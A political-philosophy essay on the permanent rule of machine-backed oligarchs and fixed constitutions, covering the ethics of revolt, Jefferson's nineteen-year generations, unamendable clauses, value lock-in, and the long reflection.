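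If a revolt is justified only when it has a reasonable chance of success, subjects could have had a right to overthrow the oligarchs last year and lost it when the last police station was automated. This condition seems to reward the oligarchs for making themselves invincible, but it gives them no right to be obeyed. It protects the people who would die in a hopeless war. A subject could therefore owe the oligarchs nothing and still do wrong by starting a war that would get her neighbours killed.

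Locke draws a similar distinction. He says a few oppressed people have a right to defend themselves even when they are sure to die, though he expects the danger to discourage them. Refusing to praise the rulers or report a neighbour may be justified even with no chance of success, provided the rulers will not punish somebody else for it.

Whether resistance is justified depends partly on what counts as success. Daniel Statman, in *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008), discusses the Jews of the Warsaw Ghetto, who fought the Germans in 1943 with almost no hope of survival. He argues that such people can successfully defend their honour even if they cannot save their lives. Defending honour may justify fighting the oligarchs' forces, but it is harder to see how it could justify risking a bystander's life.

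A failed revolt may still improve people's lives. Roberts (2026), reviewing Buchanan's *Ideology and Revolution*, says the book aims to show that struggles against domination can compel rulers to treat people with greater regard. But invincible rulers who need nobody can ignore a failed revolt, so their subjects would have to hope that the rulers chose to treat them better.

Kuran's theory suggests that nobody can know that a revolt against an ordinary dictatorship is hopeless, because even the ruler may not know how many people secretly oppose him. There is less reason for hope if most enforcers are machines, because all the hidden opponents could reveal themselves and still lose.

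Permanence also makes revolts with a tiny chance of success look worthwhile. Suppose a revolt would kill a million people and has one chance in a thousand of ending a regime that would otherwise rule eight billion people in each of the next 10,000 generations. On average, it would free 80 billion people. Someone who judged only by the expected result could approve of this revolt and, if it failed, of many more like it. Requiring that a revolt have a reasonable prospect of success rules out this reasoning, but it also means accepting that the subjects may have to live under the oligarchs for ever.

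### Acting before it is too late

Locke thought people could act against tyranny before they were helpless. He says they have "not only a right to get out of it, but to prevent it". He thought telling them to wait was like telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty afterwards.

People arguably also have a duty to prevent permanent rule. No one can have a duty to do what they are unable to do. Those who live before the point of no return may be able to stop permanent rule by voting, striking or refusing to build certain machines, whereas their descendants may be unable to stop it whatever they do. If a thousand later generations depend on one earlier generation, most of the responsibility for prevention falls on the earlier one.

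The last generation able to prevent permanent rule may not know when its last chance will come. It may also have the weakest grounds for using force, since the future oligarchs might not yet have done anything seriously wrong. If only one in 20 suspected oligarchs would have gained permanent control, attacking all of them would mean attacking 19 people who never would have. And the long series of abuses that Locke thought justified rebellion might not appear in time, because each step towards automation could seem to make life better.

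A duty to act early is therefore easier to defend when it requires precautions instead of violence. People could insist that human officers remain able to refuse unlawful orders and that no small group controls the machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much states use AI in their security forces and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They warn that companies and governments will be tempted to evade such rules because the rules give up some of AI's benefits. They also warn that the rules will achieve much less if only some countries adopt them.

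These duties would not fall equally on everyone. An engineer who designs an oligarch's police machines, or an officer who helps install them, has more opportunity to stop him than a farmer who never meets him. An officer who refuses while humans still do most of the policing may risk only her job, but if she waits until she is one of the last few human officers, she may risk her life without changing anything.

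Even if people born after the point of no return no longer had a duty to start a revolution, they would still have a duty to refuse to help oppress one another and to teach their children that people had once lived under other governments. An apparently invincible regime might still fail after 500 years because of a fault nobody foresaw, and its subjects would then need some idea of how to govern themselves.

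## Is it ever legitimate to fix values or institutions permanently?

People who fear an oligarchy might try to prevent one permanently. They could write a constitution that guarantees rights and elections, then build machines to enforce it for as long as civilisation lasts. This would be the rule-bound version of the case, in which no person rules. The constitution might be excellent, but people born a million years later would have to live under it whether they liked it or not.

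### Nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he wrote from Paris in September 1789, Jefferson denied that any generation has the right to fix values or institutions permanently. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and take what it produces without owning it. He argued that if a man could burden his land with debts for ever, he could spend his descendants' income as well as his own, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

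Jefferson then worked out how long a generation may bind a nation. He first imagined a society whose members all come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. In a real society people are born and die every day, so he used the naturalist Buffon's table of deaths to calculate when half the adults alive on a given day would be dead. The answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Since a nation acts through its majority, he concluded that its debts, laws and constitution expire when most of that majority has died, and that enforcing them for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

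Thomas Jefferson imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa to spend on food and drink, with no interest due for 19 years and 12⅝ percent a year due forever after. He thought later French people would owe the Genoese nothing.

Jefferson argued that being able to repeal laws does not leave later people as free as having those laws expire. Legislatures represent people unequally, factions capture them, and bribes corrupt them. Anyone who profits from a permanent law only has to block its repeal, but if the law expires, they have to win a new vote.

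Jefferson's formula depends on people dying. If only the ten oligarchs are ageless, most other adults still die at the usual rate, and whatever they agreed to expires with them. If nobody ages, half the adults may never die, so the formula could let one generation bind everyone forever, which is not what Jefferson wanted. He could instead have asked when the original adults would no longer be a majority. If nobody died and the adult population grew by 1 percent a year, that would take about 70 years.

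Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the plan would not work. A government that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that people give to old institutions, and the country might have no government if citizens could not agree on the next one. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so those rights would lapse too, and property would lose value as the date approached. Jefferson had argued that factions can block the repeal of a bad law, and Madison answered that they can also block the renewal of a good one.

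Madison also had a moral objection. The living inherit much more than the natural earth, and they owe something for the improvements the dead made to it. If a nation borrows to repel an invader whose rule would have harmed many later generations, it seems fair that those generations help repay the loan. Madison required only that the burdens people inherit not exceed the benefits.

A debt of permanent obedience can never be fully repaid, unlike a loan of a fixed amount. This weakens any claim by the oligarchs that their subjects owe them such obedience for building every road and hospital, however good the roads and hospitals are.

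Madison thought people who do not openly object to an established constitution have tacitly agreed to it. He thought this idea was unavoidable, since even majority rule first needs everyone's agreement, and new people are born every day. Silence may well be a sign of agreement when people could change the constitution, but it is a much weaker sign when they could not, because few people campaign for something impossible.

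Regular reviews are a possible compromise, since the old rules stay in force while people decide whether to replace them. Elster gives early examples in *Ulises revisitado*. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 had voters elect a council every seven years to review it. Poland's constitution of 1791 provided for a special assembly every 25 years, but the constitution lasted only two years. New York still asks its voters every 20 years whether they want a constitutional convention, and they declined in 2017.

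### Ulysses and the mast

Many defenders of lasting constitutions compare a nation that adopts one to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without swimming to his death. In the same way, a calm nation might limit its own powers before it is tempted to do something terrible.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. Kis explains Holmes's answer in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009): people can't decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure. If they could reopen the procedure whenever they disliked a result, they would never reach a decision. So founders who make the procedure hard to change give later generations the ability to act together.

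The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the comparison with Ulysses, who ruled out one particular act because he knew that the song would drive him mad. Later citizens merely disagree with the founders, and Waldron saw no reason to treat the founders' opinion as what the people really want. He thought a delay would be enough to protect a nation from passing hysteria. He also pointed out that Ulysses gave his sailors exact orders, whereas judges have to decide for themselves what a constitution's vague principles mean.

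Kis replies that even calm and rational people have a reason to commit to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce the right decisions. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron doesn't want to abolish, since their members use their own judgement and often disagree with the voters. But Kis's argument supports a procedure only while no better one is available, so it can't justify keeping any procedure permanently.

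Elster did more than anyone to popularise the comparison with Ulysses, but later decided that he had taken it too seriously. He quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster considers this an exaggeration, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint. France's constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king, who had threatened the assembly with troops two years earlier, had no say in the rule. A majority can also bind its successors. If 51 percent of a constitutional assembly expect to lose the next vote, they can protect a policy by requiring a 67 percent majority to change it. Elster does find some self-restraint, as when Hungary's parliament created a court in 1989–90 that could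 strike down the parliament's laws.

Holmes, in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), also rejects the comparison. Ulysses could order his crew to tie him to the mast because he was already their captain. A scattered population has no one in command and cannot give itself orders until it has rules for making decisions.

Another of Elster's doubts matters more for the rule-bound version of the case. Someone who inherits a fortune can stop himself from squandering it by buying a certificate that the bank won't cash for a year. This works because he doesn't control the bank. A society has almost nothing outside itself that can bind it in this way, so if enough people want to ignore their constitution, they can. Machines that enforced it regardless of what anybody wanted would provide the outside constraint that societies have always lacked. The usual defences of constitutions concern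 ones that people could ultimately break, so they may not apply to one that nobody could break.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Many countries already have constitutional clauses that are meant to be permanent. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, Roznai (2017) found them in 17 percent of the world's constitutions enacted from 1789 to 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 percent of those from 1989 to 2013.

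Germany has one of the best-known bans on amending parts of a constitution. Two-thirds of each house of parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, as Germany calls its constitution, according to the Constitute Project's English text, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*. But no amendment may affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. *Inviolable*, on the information site Tatsachen über Deutschland, explains that these articles protect human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

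Elster points out that the clause does not list itself among the provisions it protects. A parliament might therefore delete the clause first and then amend whatever it used to protect. Roznai thinks courts should prevent this by reading such clauses as protecting themselves. Portugal's 1976 constitution put collective ownership of the means of production beyond amendment, but in 1989 parliament amended the list of protected provisions to leave it out. The courts never considered whether this was valid.

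In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred Congress from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery four years later. Roznai argues that the Corwin Amendment could not have been permanent anyway, because a body with the power to amend a constitution cannot prevent itself from later changing its own amendments.

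He bases this on a distinction between the people's power to found a constitution and the lesser power to amend it, which they delegate as a property owner might appoint a trustee. The founders can forbid certain amendments, but they cannot limit the people's power to start again. Germany's Basic Law seems to accept this, since Article 146 says that it will lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. An unamendable clause therefore cannot bind the people permanently, but it stops a parliament from dismantling democracy through a series of ordinary amendments and forces anyone who wants to do so to admit that they are replacing the constitution.

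The people would have no such escape if machines enforced the clause even against their unanimous will. On Roznai's theory, nobody has the authority to create such a constitution, because founders have no more power than the people who come after them.

### Wills and shares

Property law has long limited how far people can control their property after they die. Suppose a woman leaves her house to her son for life, and after that to the first of her descendants who becomes a doctor. This might not happen for 200 years, and until then nobody would know who would own the house. Under the traditional English rule against perpetuities, such a gift is void unless it is certain to be settled, one way or the other, within 21 years after the death of somebody who was alive when the gift took effect.

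The judges who developed this rule assumed that everyone dies. If a will could refer to the lifetime of an ageless oligarch, the 21 years would never begin. Parliament has since replaced the old period with a fixed 125 years for most new trusts in England. That limit would work just as well if people did not age.

Company founders can also try to keep control indefinitely. Dual-class stock gives a founder's shares more votes than other people's, so he may control a company while owning a small part of it. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that this may be worthwhile at first, because the founder may be unusually good at running the company. But his advantage tends to fade, and he has a reason to stay in control even after his control starts to harm the company. Suppose he owns 10 percent of the company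 and his control reduces its value by $100 million. He loses only $10 million, so he will stay if being in charge is worth $15 million to him.

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that the extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless the other shareholders choose to extend them. Jefferson argued for expiry over repeal for the same reason. The founder could easily defeat a motion to remove him, but only the other shareholders could renew his control. An oligarch has even less reason than the founder to leave when his skills fade, since ten people who govern billions badly suffer hardly any of the harm themselves.

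### Locking in democracy

A permanent democracy seems to avoid most of what is wrong with a permanent oligarchy. Voters could dismiss any government, and people born in the year 3000 would have the same vote as the founders. Nobody would need a ruler's permission to speak or organise.

Jefferson's objection would remain, because the founders would have made a decision that nobody could reverse. Suppose that in the year 3000, 90 percent of adults want to abolish elections and hand power to a wise council. The constitution would stop them, but if it didn't, they would take from everyone born later the power they had just used. A permanent ban on abolishing elections denies each generation one choice so that later generations can make all the others. Mill similarly argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom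 to give up all his future freedom. Permanent oligarchs can't defend their rule this way, because they keep the choices for themselves.

This defence covers only rules that allow people to change their minds. A rule that elections must take place every four years leaves voters to decide what the government does, whereas Portugal's clause on collective ownership decided one of the main questions for them. Some rules protect a particular value and also help people change their minds. Free speech, for example, is valuable to the speaker and helps everyone else find out that a policy has failed. A constitution that permanently protected every existing property right could require regular elections and still leave the winners with very little to decide.

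Founders also have to define democracy before they can make it permanent. If Americans had done this in 1790, they would mostly have restricted the vote to white men with property. Under their constitution, it is still the case that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, therefore has as many senators as California, with about 39 million.

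Goldstein and Salib argue that if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create enough obliging voters to win an election. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely do what their owners want, and limiting the combined share of votes that other AI systems can have. They think many such rules would need constitutional protection. But they leave open whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally. If AI systems do, a permanent limit on their votes might be as unjust as the property qualification.

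### Who can amend the amending rule?

The rule for amending all other rules needs some protection from being changed itself. If a bare majority can change any rule, it can pass a law and then require unanimity to repeal it. But making the amending rule unchangeable would make any mistake in it permanent.

Canada gives its amending rule extra protection. According to Elster, most changes to its constitution need the consent of the federal parliament and of two-thirds of the provinces, representing half the population, but changing the amending procedure requires unanimity. This makes it hard for a majority to take control of the procedure, but it also lets one province block an improvement that all the others want. Norway and Sweden rely more on delay. An amendment there has to involve two successive parliaments, so voters can intervene in between.

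Another approach is to allow changes in only one direction. Elster reports that Romania and Hungary allowed amendments to extend certain rights but not to restrict them. A constitution might similarly allow amendments that make it easier to revise, but never ones that make it harder. Somebody would still have to decide which changes count as extensions. For example, giving the vote to 16-year-olds extends the right to vote, but also slightly reduces each existing voter's influence.

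Under a simpler principle, no majority could make its decision harder to undo than it was to make. If 51 percent can pass a law, 51 percent must be able to repeal it. Most constitutions would fail this test because, as Elster notes, assemblies usually adopt them by a simple majority and then require a larger one to amend them.

Even this principle would need protection, or 51 percent could repeal it and then entrench whatever they liked. So anyone who wants to keep revision possible has to fix at least one rule. A fixed rule is less alarming when people enforce it. The jurist Hans Kelsen, whom Roznai cites, thought a law could declare itself unrepealable but would still lose its validity if people stopped following it. Judges and police officers would eventually stop enforcing a rule that nearly everyone found absurd. If machines enforced the rule, the founders would have to get it right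 the first time.

### The danger of waiting

Someone who could fix good values permanently might feel obliged to do so. If he holds back out of respect for later generations, a person with much worse values may gain the same power and use it without hesitation, in which case his restraint would have helped nobody.

Simple arithmetic shows when this argument works. Suppose you are 70 percent sure that your values are right. The right values are worth 1 and the wrong ones nothing, so fixing yours today has an expected value of 0.7. If you wait, you have a 50 percent chance of learning the truth, and if you don't learn it, you can still fix the values you have now. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.85, as long as nobody else takes over in the meantime. If there is a chance *r* of a takeover that leaves the future worthless, waiting is better only if

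0.85 × (1 − *r*) > 0.7

This is true if *r* is below about 18 percent. More generally, if *p* is the chance that your values are right and *q* is the chance of learning the truth, waiting is better if *r* is below

*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*))

The table shows the highest risk of a takeover at which waiting is still worthwhile.

| How sure you are of your values | 10% chance of learning the truth | 50% chance | 90% chance |
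|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| 70% | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The people who are surest of their values have the least reason to wait, but they are not always the most likely to be right. Suppose five factions hold incompatible values, and each is 70 percent sure of its own. At most one can be right, so if nothing else distinguishes them, each should put its chances at no more than 20 percent. If a faction has a 20 percent chance of being right now and a 50 percent chance of learning the truth by waiting, then waiting is better unless the risk of a takeover exceeds 67 percent.

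The result also depends on how bad it is to be wrong. If the wrong values are worth half as much as the right ones, the limit in the original example falls from 18 percent to about 8 percent, because there is less to gain from learning the truth. The calculation also assumes that an attempt to fix your values is as likely to succeed today as later. Suppose instead that an attempt today has an 80 percent chance of success, a later attempt is certain to succeed, and failure leaves the future worthless. The original limit then rises to about 34 percent.

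The five factions may also create the danger that each of them fears, because a faction that expects the others to seize power has a reason to do it first. They would do better to agree on safeguards that stop any of them from taking over, while continuing to argue about values. The argument from worse successors is therefore a much better reason for protecting elections, courts and a balance of power than for imposing anybody's moral opinions. It supports imposing them only if no such safeguards would work.

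### The long reflection and viatopia

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity might put off irreversible decisions until it has made the world safe from catastrophe and spent a long time working out what a good future would be. They call this process the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on it before taking irreversible steps such as locking in values or settling other star systems.

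Goldstein and Salib worry that a long reflection would be less liberal than it sounds. An economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. Such growth changes society radically, so people who wanted to finish reflecting before any radical change would have to stop it, and might have to ban space settlement and AI development. If the long reflection only means that free people should keep arguing about how to live, they think liberal societies began it centuries ago, and they are unsure what its supporters want to add.

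A middle ground between these two readings would be to let the economy grow and forbid only a few irreversible steps, as countries already do when they protect an endangered species but allow farming. But for centuries, somebody would still have to stop every company and government from launching settlers, and an authority strong enough to do that might be strong enough to become an oligarchy. In the 70 percent example, the total risk of a takeover has to stay below 18 percent, which over 500 years allows a risk of only about 1 in 2,600 a year.

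Caplan's estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism give a rough idea of whether that is realistic. Waiting would be worth the risk at his general figure of 5 percent over a thousand years, but not at the 25 percent he gives for a world with a single government. A long reflection that needed a world government could therefore defeat its own purpose. These estimates are little more than guesses, and they leave out other ways the future could become worthless.

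An artificial superintelligence might do in an hour the reflecting that would take humans millions of years. Goldstein and Salib ask what should happen if it reached conclusions that most people rejected. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but a superintelligence that could only try to persuade them might not change very much.

In *Viatopia* (2026), a more recent proposal, MacAskill recommends aiming for an intermediate stage from which society could steer itself towards a wonderful future. People would not have to stop and think first. He defines this stage, a viatopia, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible future. It would probably include material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, better collective decisions, and as many open options as possible.

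Goldstein and Salib think this threshold could lead to the wrong choice. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, end democracy and run society indefinitely. The coup has a 20 percent chance of working and would then achieve 50 percent of the value of the best possible future. Ordinary liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45 percent. The coup is worth only 10 percent on average, but it is the only plan that could reach a viatopia.

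MacAskill could reply that the threshold describes an outcome worth reaching and does not tell anyone to risk everything to reach it. He could recommend liberal institutions here because they have the higher expected value. But Goldstein and Salib favour whichever institutions are likely to produce the most value, so if the same coup had a 95 percent chance of success, it would have an expected value of 47.5 percent and they would have to prefer it. Their argument for liberalism therefore depends on coups by well-meaning people usually turning out badly. That is reasonable to believe, but it does not give people a right against a coup that would turn out well.

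### Noticing mistakes

Goldstein and Salib think that ordinary markets and democracy would do better than either proposal, mostly because they handle mistakes better. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Peaceful ways of removing governments should become more valuable in the far future, because people will know less about which policies are right and a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy for much longer.

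Elections also affect what leaders spend money on. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion and needs the support of 1,000 people. He can give each of them $1 million, and no public project is likely to please them as much. If he needs the support of five million voters, he can give each of them only $200, so he does better to spend it on a clean water system worth $500 to each of them. Political scientists call this selectorate theory. Immortal oligarchs who rely on machines may not need to buy anyone's support, and would then pay for clean water only if they wanted people to have it.

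Goldstein and Salib doubt that values would easily become fixed in a liberal society. They point out that the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which no institution in history has had. Elections, rights and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent such an institution, and they see no obvious reason why people who have these protections would give them up. They also doubt that people can easily protect their beliefs from argument. A zealot can avoid opposing views by retreating to the desert, but he may then die without followers, and if he goes out to preach he risks being convinced by someone else.

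They add that fixed values might not matter very much, because markets can serve people well even when buyers and sellers are selfish. This seems too optimistic to me, because markets serve people with money and elections serve people with votes. The American South before the Civil War had markets and elections, and an elected Congress passed the Corwin Amendment. The people with the most to gain from correcting that mistake could not vote on it. Markets and elections are good at correcting mistakes that buyers and voters notice and care about, so a society that had permanently settled who could vote and own property might never correct its worst ones.

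### How much should the far future count?

Schmidt and Barrett take seriously the argument that, if institutions can last for millions of years, their effect on the distant future should decide which ones we choose. Most people think it is justified to override some rights and procedures in an emergency to save many lives. Since vastly more people may live in the future than are alive today, every choice of institutions that affects them could count as an emergency of this kind. Schmidt and Barrett cite the philosopher John Halstead, who argues that under almost every theory of democracy, sufficiently high stakes can outweigh the value of voting.

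Some moral theories count against this conclusion. One is that many small harms cannot add up to something worse than one great harm. Another is that bringing extra people into existence is neither good nor bad, which would make the stakes smaller, though not for people who will exist anyway.

Treating the future as an emergency is also a problem. Emergency powers are tolerable partly because emergencies end, but the future will contain enormous numbers of people for a very long time, if not always, so a government could claim those powers every year. Schmidt and Barrett think that even people who care mainly about the distant future should be alarmed by a permanent state of emergency, since it could fix bad values in place or lead to lasting totalitarian rule.

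Tiny probabilities create another problem. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives saves a thousand lives on average, so anyone who goes by averages should prefer it to saving a hundred people for certain. By the same reasoning, a founder could justify almost any permanent constitution if it made a good future very slightly more likely. Schmidt and Barrett reply that institutions have a much better chance than individuals of affecting the long term, so choices between institutions should depend on tiny probabilities less often. But a large effect may be harmful, and nobody can predict well what a constitution will do in 10,000 years.

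This uncertainty is a reason to judge institutions partly by how well they improve. Schmidt and Barrett discuss proposals to make institutions better at experimenting and learning, instead of designing them to produce a particular distant outcome. They also suggest freedom as a default, because free societies are less likely to fix their values too early and may learn more from trying different ways of living. The one systematic comparison that Schmidt and Barrett know of found that democracies did more for later generations, even though democratic politicians tend to think about the next election and future people cannot vote. Authoritarian governments also have a poor record on the environment.

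Ordinary voters know very little about the distant future, but Schmidt and Barrett point out that experts may not know much more. This weakens one argument for letting experts make decisions about it. Someone who has studied pandemics can advise a government about the next one, but nobody has been able to check whether a plan for the next million years worked.
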